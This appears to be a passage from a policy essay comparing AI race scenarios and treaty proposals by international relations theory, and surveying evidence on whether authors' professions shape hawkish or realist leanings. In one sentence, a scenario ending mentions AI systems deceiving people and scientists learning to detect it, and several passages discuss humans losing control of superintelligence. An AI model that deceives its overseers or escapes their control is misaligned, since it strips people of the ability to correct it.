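Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect less of a country such as Canada. It can strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and new pathogens, and encourage the use of reliable AI. Avoiding the worst dangers probably requires cooperation between all the governments with authority over the most advanced AI companies. If those governments are unwilling, the others should lay the foundations of an agreement for them to join later.

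A realist would ask why they should ever join. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main answer is that humans are unlikely to control a superintelligence built by 2030, so even the winner of the race would lose. In the race game used earlier, this lowers the payoff for racing alone below the payoff for mutual restraint. This argument won't persuade a government that expects to keep control of its system.

### Who would check the winner?

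Hyperpower deals with a government that controls the only superintelligence, which would give it "effective omnipotence" over everyone else. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't treat this future as safe even if the government is American. They doubt that a well-established democracy could restrain a faction that controlled both the AI and the army. They suggest placing the system under an international organisation whose members include rival military superpowers, so that each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it.

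Aschenbrenner relies on courts, elections and generals to restrain an American winner, while this proposal relies on foreign armed forces. The proposed institution therefore works through a balance of power. Its main weakness is that a state that seized the superintelligence would have little to fear from retaliation. The threat of retaliation could work only if the other members noticed the attempt and acted before it was complete.

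Agreements in the Brussels scenarios depend more on inspection. In "Arms race", China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028, and the United States refuses because nobody could verify it. Better inspection might have changed that decision, but not the President's refusal in *AI 2027*, so coding both only as refusals would miss this difference.

In "Diplomacy", the American and Chinese leaders refuse to stop developing AI at home but agree to restrict the public release of stronger models. Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, so this promise is easy to check. The scenario has two endings. The two governments have much the same interests in both, and which ending occurs depends largely on research. In one, scientists learn to detect deception by AI systems, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that the International Atomic Energy Agency enforces. In the other, safety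 research lags and hardware checks remain doubtful. In 2031 the United States permits a limited trial of its best system, and China does the same within days.

### Racing and cheating in Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* lets people make these choices themselves. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Unlike exercises played only by American officials, the game has a Chinese team that can hit back. The main rules are:

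- Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.
- In each two-year turn, a team may take two policy actions and must decide how to use its research capacity. All teams commit before seeing one another's moves, and they can keep moves secret.
- A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice and partly from each team's military, cyber and "soft" power.
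- Teams have their own victory conditions, but in some outcomes everybody loses.
- After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply. Stronger verification makes cheating harder.
- A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

The teams usually formed national blocs. The Chinese government and its company often behaved as a single team without being told to. American companies wanted favours in return for helping their government, and more often acted without its knowledge. Companies lectured governments about safety but neglected it themselves. No team postponed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader near the end. Players in the Chinese government role took safety at least as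 seriously as those in the American one.

These patterns are by role, so they don't show whether officials played differently from students. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences. The other groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among others. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Nearly half the games took place in Britain. China's conduct in the game is therefore evidence of what Western AI specialists expect of China.

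Some of the findings largely reflect the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments responded too slowly, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also found that nationalisation was easier in China, but an American team that tried it had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts. They call the game implicitly zero-sum and acknowledge that, as its designers and facilitators, they pushed the stories in particular directions.

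Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated. This may be weaker evidence for realism than it looks, because a single cheat is enough to break a treaty, so most treaties could fail even if most players were fairly trustworthy. If four teams each comply 84 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four will comply in only half of games (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). A realist could fairly answer that one cheat is enough in the real world too, especially as the cheats in these games tended to have a lot of research capacity.

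Timing also matters, because several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, when players have no later dealings to protect and even institutionalists would expect cheating. Each team that deployed then rolled separately for safety, and one failure spoiled the ending for everyone. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, two would both be safe 64 per cent of the time, and three only 51 per cent. The risk therefore rises with each team that deploys, even if all of them are careful. The designers made the game mainly for teaching, and this rule may well persuade players that coordination matters, but it doesn't test that claim.

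The victory conditions gave players a motive to attack a leader or to deploy without delay, but the players still chose to do so. Designers could test how much the motive mattered by changing one rule at a time. For example, they might score governments on their own citizens' welfare, or hide the number of turns, and see whether treaties last longer. They would also need better records, because the facilitators filled in the standard form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

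The facilitators themselves came to favour an agreement that would guarantee the autonomy of democratic and non-democratic governments alike, whoever won. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such a guarantee was in place. They also ask what would stop the winner from breaking its promise. Aschenbrenner's offer to China raises the same problem, since China would have to trust the United States to keep its word.

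### A different theory or a different point of view?

| Question | *Advanced AI possible futures* (alternative futures) | *AI National Security Scenarios* (mainly recommendation) | *Intelligence Rising* (rules and play) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | Governments, and companies that can defy them: mixed | Governments, companies and AI systems: mixed | Two national blocs, in most games: mostly realist |
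| 2. What do states want? | Security and, for Europe, independence: defensive realist | Security and prosperity: mixed | Power, which counts towards victory: realist |
| 3. Do they count gains relatively? | Mainly when AI could be decisive: mixed | Yes, but less so when everyone could lose control: mixed | Yes, largely because of the rules: realist |
| 4. What does a lead bring? | Alarm in China, and leverage over allies: realist | A risk of tyranny, whoever leads: defensive realist | An attack by the runner-up: defensive realist |
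| 5. Does a rival's type of government matter? | Very little: structural realist | Very little, since no winner is safe: close to structural realist | Mainly at home, through elections and control of companies: mixed |
| 6. What makes an agreement hold? | Inspection: institutionalist | International bodies, with rival armed forces behind them: mixed | Verification, though it often fails: institutionalist |
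| 7. What prevents war? | Nuclear threats, then outside monitors: mixed | Rough parity and agreements on military AI: mixed | Guarantees of autonomy, in the facilitators' view: institutionalist |

*Intelligence Rising* leans towards realism, but several of its realist answers come from the game's rules. In the other two works, no theory accounts for a majority of the answers. None of the three offers a new account of how Washington and Beijing treat each other. Without Europe, the two superpowers in "Arms race" would behave in much the same way until they needed a mediator.

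The scenarios differ most clearly on the fifth question. Aschenbrenner assumes that American power protects other democracies, while the Brussels and Canadian works both consider how it could harm them. This is partly because they follow different countries' choices, and a writer in Washington has less reason to imagine losing access to American AI. They also differ in theory, because the Brussels and Canadian works call for outside checks instead of trusting a democratic winner. The writers' nationalities might explain the difference just as well as their professions do.

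None of the scenario sets compared so far comes from an institution in China or anywhere else outside the West. The Centre for Future Generations thanks experts at Concordia AI, in Beijing, for their comments, but its published list of advisers includes nobody from Concordia AI. In every set, Western writers or mostly Western players decide what China does. A Chinese set would be especially informative on the fourth and fifth questions, because its writers would have to say whether they fear an American lead in itself or the kind of government that would hold it.

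## Does professional training shape how people judge world politics?

An AI researcher and a defence analyst may disagree about China because their training taught them different things. They may also have chosen fields that suited beliefs they already held, which social scientists call self-selection. Or their jobs may reward different conclusions. To infer an author's theory of international relations from their career, a reader needs to know which of these explanations applies and how strong the effect is.

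### How to tell the links apart

| Link | Views on entering the field | Views some years later | Private and public views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Much like other people's | Closer to the field's | The same |
| Self-selection | Already distinctive | Still distinctive, by about as much | The same |
| Job rewards | Much like other people's | Closer to the employer's, at least in public | Different, unless people come to believe what they say |

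Suppose recruits to a security institute average 60 on a scale from 0 (dovish) to 100 (hawkish) when they start, and a comparison group averages 50. Five years later the averages are 65 and 52. Selection accounts for the initial 10-point gap. The recruits then moved 5 points and the comparison group moved 2, so something about the work probably accounts for the extra 3. But if the recruits average 65 when they sign their answers and only 62 when they answer anonymously, and signing made no difference at the start, pressure to conform could explain all 3 points.

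None of the foreign policy surveys below follows the same people over time, so they can't separate the links this cleanly. Research on economics students comes closer.

### Economics students and the prisoner's dilemma

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a one-off prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Players met beforehand in groups of three but chose in separate rooms, and the payment method kept them from working out what the others had chosen.

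In 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. Part of the gap arose because men defected more often, but about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers allowed for sex, year of study and the rules of each version of the game. When players could make each other unenforceable promises to cooperate, economics majors defected 28.6 per cent of the time and the others 25.9 per cent.

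Economics students may defect because they expect others to, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Frank and colleagues asked students in an advanced economics course what they would do if their partner was certain to cooperate, 18 of 31 (58 per cent) said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of students outside economics. In terms of the earlier race game, the two groups seem to have valued the outcomes differently, whatever they believed about p, the chance that the other side cooperates.

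In games without promises, first- and second-year economics majors defected 73.7 per cent of the time, 20 percentage points more than other students in those years (53.7 per cent). Among third- and fourth-years the gap was 30 points (70.0 against 40.2 per cent). Much of the difference was already present among the younger students, which suggests self-selection, though they may already have taken some economics. The gap was larger among the older students because those in other subjects cooperated more than their younger counterparts, while older economics majors behaved much like younger ones. These figures compare different students at each stage, so they are weak evidence that individual students changed.

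Frank and colleagues also surveyed three classes at the start and end of a semester, asking, for example, whether students would return a lost envelope containing $100. Students' answers most often became less honest in a microeconomics class that emphasized the prisoner's dilemma, less often in one taught by a specialist in Maoist China's economy, and least often in an astronomy class. The researchers still call the evidence that training causes the difference "clearly less compelling" than the evidence that a difference exists.

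Later work has not settled the matter. Bauman and Rose (2011) studied charitable donations and, according to a review by Ifcher and Zarghamee, found signs of self-selection among economics students, and an effect of training only on students who took economics courses without majoring in the subject. Yezer et al. (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation*, object that students who come to expect less cooperation may have corrected a mistake, so researchers should compare students' expectations with how people actually behave. The same caution applies to a defence analyst who expects more cheating on treaties after ten years in the job.

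### Theory and politics among scholars

Scholars of international relations have more training in the subject than anyone, yet the theories they favour still correlate with their politics. *Politics and Paradigm Preferences* (Rathbun, 2012) used a TRIP survey of 2,724 scholars in ten countries, with a response rate of 46.4 per cent. Respondents named their school of thought and placed themselves on a political scale from 1 (very liberal or left) to 7 (very conservative or right).

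| School | Average political position |
|---|---|
| Realists | 3.49 |
| Institutionalists | 2.68 |
| Constructivists | 2.46 |
| Marxists | 1.61 |
| All respondents | 2.71 |

Realists were the furthest right, but half of them placed themselves left of centre. A scholar's school of thought was also a weak predictor of their individual politics. Together with sex, academic rank, research topic and views on method, it accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in political position.

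The link was weaker among positivists, who think scholars should study politics objectively, much as natural scientists study nature. It was strongest among those who rejected positivism without joining its radical critics. A scientific outlook might therefore help people keep their politics out of their theories, although the survey can't show whether this applies to AI researchers. Rathbun acknowledges not knowing whether conservatives are drawn to realism or years of studying realism make people more conservative.

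Scholars who decline to name a school still have theoretical leanings. *The Myth of the Eclectic IR Scholar* reports a 2020 survey that measured how far nearly 2,000 scholars agreed with statements about states, institutions, ideas and other subjects. The answers showed a divide between realists and institutionalists, and scholars who claimed no school varied greatly in their beliefs. This gives some support to classifying scenario authors who never mention a theory.

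A scholar's theoretical school is a poor guide to how hawkish they are. In September 2002, 33 scholars, including Waltz, Jervis and Mearsheimer, signed an open letter in the *New York Times* against invading Iraq. Famous scholars may not be typical, though. A better test would compare how each school answers policy questions in surveys such as *TRIP Around the World* (Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney, 2012), which covered faculty in 20 countries.

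### Realists without training

People can hold realist views without having studied any theory. Kertzer and McGraw (2012), in *Folk Realism*, treated realism as a belief system that ordinary citizens hold to different degrees, and measured how it is related to personality, political knowledge and views on foreign policy. In a laboratory experiment, they also varied how much people knew about a foreign conflict to see whether uncertainty pushes them towards realism, as the theory implies. Many of the mechanisms realists describe worked only on people who already held realist views. Two readers with the same limited information about a Chinese AI project might therefore draw opposite conclusions from it.

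Drezner re-examined three decades of polls and experiments and concluded that Americans are quite comfortable with the logic of power politics, contrary to what most scholars assume. A master's thesis by Snider reports results consistent with a link between support for realist policy and poorer knowledge of past American interventions. The thesis is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that people become realists by learning more history.

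Experts may differ from the public less than one would expect from their training. In a 2022 review, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results, each from one experiment run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and 12 waves of opinion surveys covering 43 years. He found that political scientists exaggerate the gap in how the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in attitudes between elites and citizens came from the elites' personal characteristics rather than their expertise.

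A field can look hawkish because of who enters it, even if training changes nobody's views. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women in every profession favour a hard line on China. A field that is 80 per cent male will then be 56 per cent hawkish, while a population split evenly between the sexes will be 50 per cent hawkish. A fair comparison of AI researchers with security analysts would therefore have to allow for age, sex, nationality and party.

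### Hawks in Washington

The evidence on security professionals concerns their hawkishness, which is different from realism. *What Do Think Tanks Think?* (2022) compares international relations professors with analysts at 20 influential American think tanks, including RAND and CNAS. The researchers emailed 868 professors and 823 analysts between October 2018 and January 2019. The analysts scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than the professors on a scale of support for using military force, and the gap narrowed but did not close when the researchers controlled for political ideology. About 86 per cent of analysts favoured sending ships through the South China Sea in response to Chinese actions there, compared with 66 per cent of professors.

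Even with a gap of that size, the two groups overlap a great deal. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen analyst will be more hawkish than a randomly chosen professor about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

The researchers favour self-selection as the explanation. Analysts cared much more than professors about influencing policy, and hawks may seek jobs that offer influence. Older analysts were no more hawkish than younger ones, which is evidence against the job gradually making people more hawkish. But age is a rough measure of experience, since each generation entered the field at a different time. New analysts might also adapt within months. Professors who had worked for the federal government were over half a standard deviation more hawkish than their colleagues, which either selection or government experience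 could explain. The researchers also found little sign that institutes choose hawks for their expertise, but an institute could prefer hawks for other reasons.

In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) looked for direct evidence that jobs reward certain views. They surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals about China in 2023 and interviewed 55. Half of those surveyed had to enter their names before answering, and the others could stay anonymous. About 22 per cent said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more hawkish ones.

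Across the whole sample, giving a name made little difference to people's answers. Among those who reported pressure, however, people who gave their names were a quarter to half a point more hawkish on several questions, on a five-point scale. This result is suggestive, but Cerny and Truex had not planned the comparison, the group was small, and some people left the survey when asked for a name. Only 6.3 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey.

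In the interviews, Cerny and Truex also found what they call "discourse mirroring", in which professionals present their advice in the prevailing language of threat because it persuades more people. This makes them appear more hawkish than they are. For example, an analyst might recommend talks with China about AI as a way to "win the competition". A coder who classified the proposal by its vocabulary would call it realist, even if it depended entirely on inspection and repeated dealings.

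Funding could also reward some conclusions. The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* found that 21 of the 27 American think tanks whose donors it could identify took money from the defence sector. The Quincy Institute campaigns for military restraint, so it has a stake in the argument. Its figures show an incentive but don't establish that anybody changed a conclusion because of it.

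### What the China survey leaves open about AI

Cerny and Truex found less agreement among security professionals than talk of a Washington consensus suggests. After weighting for party and other characteristics, about 78 per cent of those who answered anonymously wanted the United States to cooperate with China on shared concerns. Only 34 per cent thought that American and allied security would be in danger without rapid action to contain China. Cerny and Truex also asked whether the two countries would be at peace if China were a democracy like the United States, a question close to the fifth one in the coding scheme. Some 37 per cent agreed, 30 per cent disagreed and most of the rest were neutral. Many security professionals evidently don't share the structural realist view that regime type doesn't matter.

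None of the nine questions in that part of the survey mentioned AI, and everyone in the sample worked on foreign policy or national security, so the results can't show how these professionals differ from AI researchers or people in effective altruism. A survey comparing the three groups would need to ask them all the same questions, such as how likely China is to keep a verified limit on AI training, and whether an American lead would make war more or less likely. It would also need to ask how soon they expect superintelligence and how decisive they think it would be. Otherwise, a disagreement about technology could be mistaken for a disagreement about states. Randomly asking some respondents for their names, as Cerny and Truex did, would help detect pressure within each profession.

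### Accuracy is a separate question

Even if profession strongly predicted leaning, readers could not use it to decide whose forecasts to trust. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic predictions from 284 experts. Their professional background, their experience, and whether they were realists or institutionalists made very little difference to their accuracy. Their style of thinking mattered more. People who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than hedgehogs, who explained most things by one big idea.

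How people think may also affect how they judge world politics. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people who judge by intuition favour retaliation and shows of resolve, while those who think carefully tend to favour diplomacy. They support this with an experiment on time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American officials of the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. A quick judgement that a rival will cheat can still be correct, so their argument doesn't show that diplomacy is the right policy in any given case.

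### What to expect of scenario authors

This evidence suggests that an author's profession only modestly changes the odds that they have a particular leaning. Security analysts are probably more hawkish on average than academics, with many exceptions, and a hawk may be a liberal who wants American primacy. If the link exists mainly because people choose jobs that fit their views, those views should also appear in work they wrote before taking the job. Authors who write for officials in Washington may sound more hawkish than they are.

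AI researchers may well write realist scenarios without having read any realist theory. The studies are not direct evidence about people in effective altruism. The movement might attract people who already worry about harm to humanity as a whole, and who would therefore tend to see a danger that both governments share. But they could still expect governments to race, and Frank and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma might, if anything, make them more likely to expect this.

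Scenario authors also have to imagine what another government would think, and this may strengthen their existing views. In three experiments, Kertzer and Renshon found that taking someone else's perspective made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish. Two authors who try to see AI from Beijing's point of view could end up disagreeing more than when they started.

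## Do the scenario authors' backgrounds predict their leanings?

One would naturally expect people who work in national security to write realist scenarios, and AI researchers and effective altruists to write institutionalist ones. If so, a larger share of the works by security authors than of those by AI researchers and effective altruists will lean realist. If the shares are about equal, background does not predict leaning, and if the security authors' share is smaller, the relationship is the opposite of the expected one.

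There are reasons to expect AI researchers to write about races between governments more often than security analysts do. AI researchers are more likely to believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and almost any government would race for an advantage that large. Security analysts know how slowly armed forces adopt new technology, and they have seen enemies sign arms agreements and mostly keep them.

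A fair test compares the groups' forecasts separately from their recommendations. Otherwise, a gloomy prediction by one group and a hopeful proposal by the other could look like a difference between their theories of international relations.

### MIRI's treaty proposal

The comparison needs one more work, a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main terms are:

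- The coalition bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
- Members find existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
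- Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
- Countries that stay outside face export controls and sanctions. If these fail, members may disrupt a dangerous project by other means.
- An Executive Council governs the treaty. At first its only members are the United States and China.

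The training limit is strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow, though people could keep using existing models.

The research ban follows from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the requirement falls to a hundredth in a little over four years (3<sup>4.2</sup> ≈ 100). A model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would then take 10<sup>22</sup>, and a developer could train it without permission. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor them.

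Their premises are less detailed about states than about computing. They think an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before someone else did. They expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding chips. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign today, but believe leaders would be willing to if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. Friedman's objection to the "awakening" in *AI 2040* also applies here, because a leader could understand the danger and still expect the rival to cheat.

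On the seven questions, the proposal leans institutionalist, with some realist enforcement. States seek safety from a shared danger, the United States gives up its lead, and the agreement depends mainly on inspection. Scher and colleagues would also start with confidence-building steps and add commitments later, much as Jervis advised. But the two strongest states govern the treaty because they are the strongest, and their type of government makes no difference, as a structural realist would expect. The consequences of a lead depend mainly on the technology, which Scher and colleagues think nobody could control. They only partly answer the seventh question, on what prevents war. A halt would remove some of the new weapons that might tempt a state to strike first.

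The enforcement terms are more convincing against a small country than against a member of the Executive Council. Sanctions or sabotage might stop a small country, but if China or the United States cheated, the other's main threat would be to leave the treaty and resume the race. That threat weakens if the country that cheated is already close to superintelligence.

### The works side by side

The table groups authors by their main field and employer. "Not identified" means that no project funder has been established.

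| Work | Authors and training | Employer and community | Funder | Forecast | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo (philosophy, AI governance), Larsen (AI safety), Lifland (forecasting), Dean (computer science), Alexander (blogger) | AI Futures Project; AI risk | Mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor | Realist | None |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Larsen as lead author, with colleagues | AI Futures Project; AI risk | As above | A race by default: realist | Institutionalist, with realist enforcement |
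| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner (economics, AI safety) | Formerly OpenAI; EA, AI and finance | Not identified | Offensive realist | Liberal primacy |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks (AI safety), Schmidt and Wang (technology business) | An AI safety group and technology companies | Not identified | Defensive realist | Mostly defensive realist |
| MIRI's treaty | Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta (technical governance) | MIRI; AI risk | Not identified | No treaty until leaders see the danger: unclear | Institutionalist, with realist enforcement |
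| *Intelligence Rising* | Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (AI research and risk) | Mainly Oxford and Cambridge at first; AI risk | Not identified | None; rules and play lean realist | Guarantees of autonomy: institutionalist |
| RAND's eight futures | Pavel and colleagues (policy analysis) | RAND; security | Gifts and RAND's own income | None; the futures vary | None tied to one theory |
| RAND's Day After exercises | Predd, Smith and colleagues (policy analysis) | RAND; security | Gifts and RAND's own income | None; the designers chose China's moves | Players disagreed: mixed |
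| *Superpowers and AGI* | Stokes (Indo-Pacific security) | CNAS, formerly the White House; security | Not identified | Mixed, with realism most common | Mixed |
| *Advanced AI possible futures* | A policy team with outside advisers | Centre for Future Generations; European policy | Not identified | None; the futures vary | None tied to one theory |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* | Cass-Beggs and da Mota (policy research) | CIGI; AI risk and government | Not identified; Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop | None; the futures vary | Common limits, with rival forces behind them: mixed |

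Six of these works are mainly by authors from AI or effective altruism. Judged by the voice each mainly uses, four lean realist (*AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Intelligence Rising*) and two lean institutionalist. The security institutes produced two works that can be classified, RAND's eight futures and *Superpowers and AGI*, and no theory has a majority in either. The hypothesis therefore fails this test. The realist shares, 67 per cent against none, favour its opposite, but they come from only eight works.

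The two groups seem to differ more in range than in leaning. AI authors wrote the clearest realist works and both treaties, while the security institutes' works fall in between. One likely reason is that RAND and CNAS analysts often prepare officials for several possibilities, whereas an independent author is free to argue for one. The test also can't compare forecasts properly, because the RAND works make none and *Superpowers and AGI* assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is near.

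### Where the two groups overlap

The authors are harder to sort into two groups than the table suggests, because a coder could place Aschenbrenner or Schmidt in either one. Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, then for OpenAI's Superalignment team on the safety of future systems, and later founded an investment firm. His essay reads like the work of a national security hawk. Schmidt ran Google and later chaired the US National Security Commission on AI. Moving one of their two works to the security group would narrow the gap between the groups from 67 percentage points to 27, and moving both would close it.

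The backgrounds of the AI Futures Project's staff are easier to classify. According to the project's blog, Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to join AI Impacts, a forecasting group, and then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and OpenAI. Larsen did safety research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Dean studied computer science at Harvard, concentrating on hardware and security. None of the project's published staff biographies mentions a career in defence or diplomacy.

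Careers in government are common at CNAS. Daniel Remler, who wrote *Red Lines* (2026) on the risks of China's advanced AI, led AI policy in a State Department office. Janet Egan, who co-wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), was a director in the Australian prime minister's department.

The groups also advise and work with one another. Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on drafts of MIRI's treaty. Dean made suggestions for a CNAS report on global computing power, and Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Cass-Beggs and Avin, whose works appear in separate rows of the table, co-wrote a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. Pavel and colleagues interviewed mainly AI experts for RAND's eight futures, and warn that these may reflect the experts' technical interests. A security institute's scenarios can therefore contain a good deal of AI researchers' thinking.

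The funding overlaps as well. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, covering all its work from health to defence. About 39 per cent came from the Air Force, the Army, the office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies, and about 19 per cent from contributions and foundations. The *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, however, pays for its work with gifts and RAND's income from operations, so the Pentagon does not commission its research, although defence contracts may contribute indirectly.

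Several of the donors are prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND thanks Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn for supporting the division that includes the AGI centre. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the grantmaker most closely associated with effective altruism. Tallinn is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports the AI Futures Project. RAND and the AI Futures Project, which look furthest apart in the table, therefore share a donor.

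Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He used it for technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a research centre on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, even though part of it paid for general expertise on China.

CNAS has a similar mixture of supporters. In the year to September 2023, CNAS listed Open Philanthropy among the donors of $500,000 or more, alongside the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and an office of the US Air Force. Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and Founders Pledge were in a lower band. Open Philanthropy also recommended a three-year grant of about $4.8 million for CNAS's AI policy work, again under the heading of AI risk.

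These disclosures don't show that donors shaped any conclusion. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, and CNAS says it keeps sole control of its research. Funders can still affect a field by paying security analysts to study AGI when they might otherwise have studied something else. This would help explain why RAND has so many AGI papers, but not why those papers disagree.

### Comparing authors who share a background

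Some of the best evidence comes from cases in which the authors' background is much the same and their conclusions differ.

One small team forecast a race in *AI 2027* and recommended a coordinated delay in *AI 2040*, backed by what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The two works differ mostly because one is a forecast and the other is a recommendation. The comparison is imperfect, since they appeared 15 months apart and Larsen was the lead author of *AI 2040*, but no one changed professions in a way that could explain the change of theory.

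*Situational Awareness*, Deogin's critique of it, and MIRI's treaty also come from people concerned about AI risk. Scher and colleagues reject Aschenbrenner's strategy, which they describe as an attempt to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead would give people enough time to learn how to control superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues think this may take decades. If they agreed with him on that point, they would lose much of their case against racing.

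RAND's authors differ almost as widely, though they all share an employer and write about the same two countries. Pavel and colleagues measure every future by America's relative power. Frelinger and Mueller would neither try to win the race nor try to slow it down. In another paper, which RAND described in a newsletter, researchers argue that some cooperation would probably leave both the United States and China better placed, though it would take deliberate diplomacy.

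CNAS authors are similarly split. In a report presented in April 2025 (CNAS, 2025), Bill Drexel concludes that there is little prospect of meaningful cooperation with China on AI and that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible. He blames "China's diplomatic intransigence", so his argument depends on how China behaves and is closer to liberal primacy than to structural realism. Stokes, writing for CNAS in August 2026, leaves more room for diplomacy. CNAS notes in his report that prospects for diplomacy had improved in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference.

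The collection from Perry World House and RAND comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its editors asked several experts to write about the same race at the same time. Most of the contributors are political scientists who study security, and they did not all take a realist view. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, and that the larger danger is that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. Mueller sets out three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. The first two are forms of deterrence, and the third would fit an institutionalist view.

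The contribution by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe fits the hypothesis least well, because they are security scholars who propose an institution that works through self-interest and information. They think AI falls into a "dead zone" for traditional arms control, because its civilian and military uses often look identical and inspectors would have to examine a state's secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military AI distinguishable. Companies would join to get access to government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets.

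Vaynman and Volpe have doubts about inspection and MIRI is confident in it, but the two proposals involve inspecting different things. MIRI's inspectors would limit the size of every training run, whatever its purpose, so they would not need to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. They would still need access to commercially valuable data centres, so MIRI's design does not remove that part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection.

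The contrast between Miles Brundage and Kreps gives the hypothesis some support. Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, warns that unrestrained competition is already leading companies to neglect safety, and calls for baseline standards and verification. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks faster development might be stabilising. But one pair is only an illustration, especially since Vaynman and Volpe share much of Brundage's interest in standards.

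Profession may have more influence on which parts of a plan people notice. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed *AI 2040* in a Planned Obsolescence post. The post calls the plan "an arms control deal" but mostly discusses the benefits of letting everyone see all AI research. METR had just spent months on a study of AI companies that were allowed to redact what they disclosed. The review mentions the loss of much of the United States' lead as a political obstacle. A defence analyst might have begun with that loss, even if both reviewers held the same theory of how states behave.

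### What a handful of works can prove

Suppose a researcher has five works by security authors, four of which lean realist, and five by AI authors, two of which lean realist. The shares are 80 and 40 per cent, which looks like strong support for the hypothesis.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If background made no difference, any six of the ten works would be equally likely to be the realist ones. There are 210 ways to choose six works out of ten, and 110 of them split the realist works between the groups at least as unevenly as four to two, in either direction. The probability, or two-sided p-value, is therefore 110/210, or about 0.52.

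With five works in each group, only a very lopsided result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Five realist works in one group and one in the other would pass (p just under 0.05), but four and one would not (p = 0.21). The actual count, four of the six AI works and neither of the two security works, gives a p-value of 0.43. This result counts against the hypothesis only in that the predicted difference is missing, and it can't establish the opposite.

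A researcher would need about 23 works in each group, by the standard approximation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 80 and 40 per cent, and a few more if using Fisher's test. Detecting a smaller difference, such as that between 60 and 40 per cent, would require nearly 100 works in each group, probably more than have been published.

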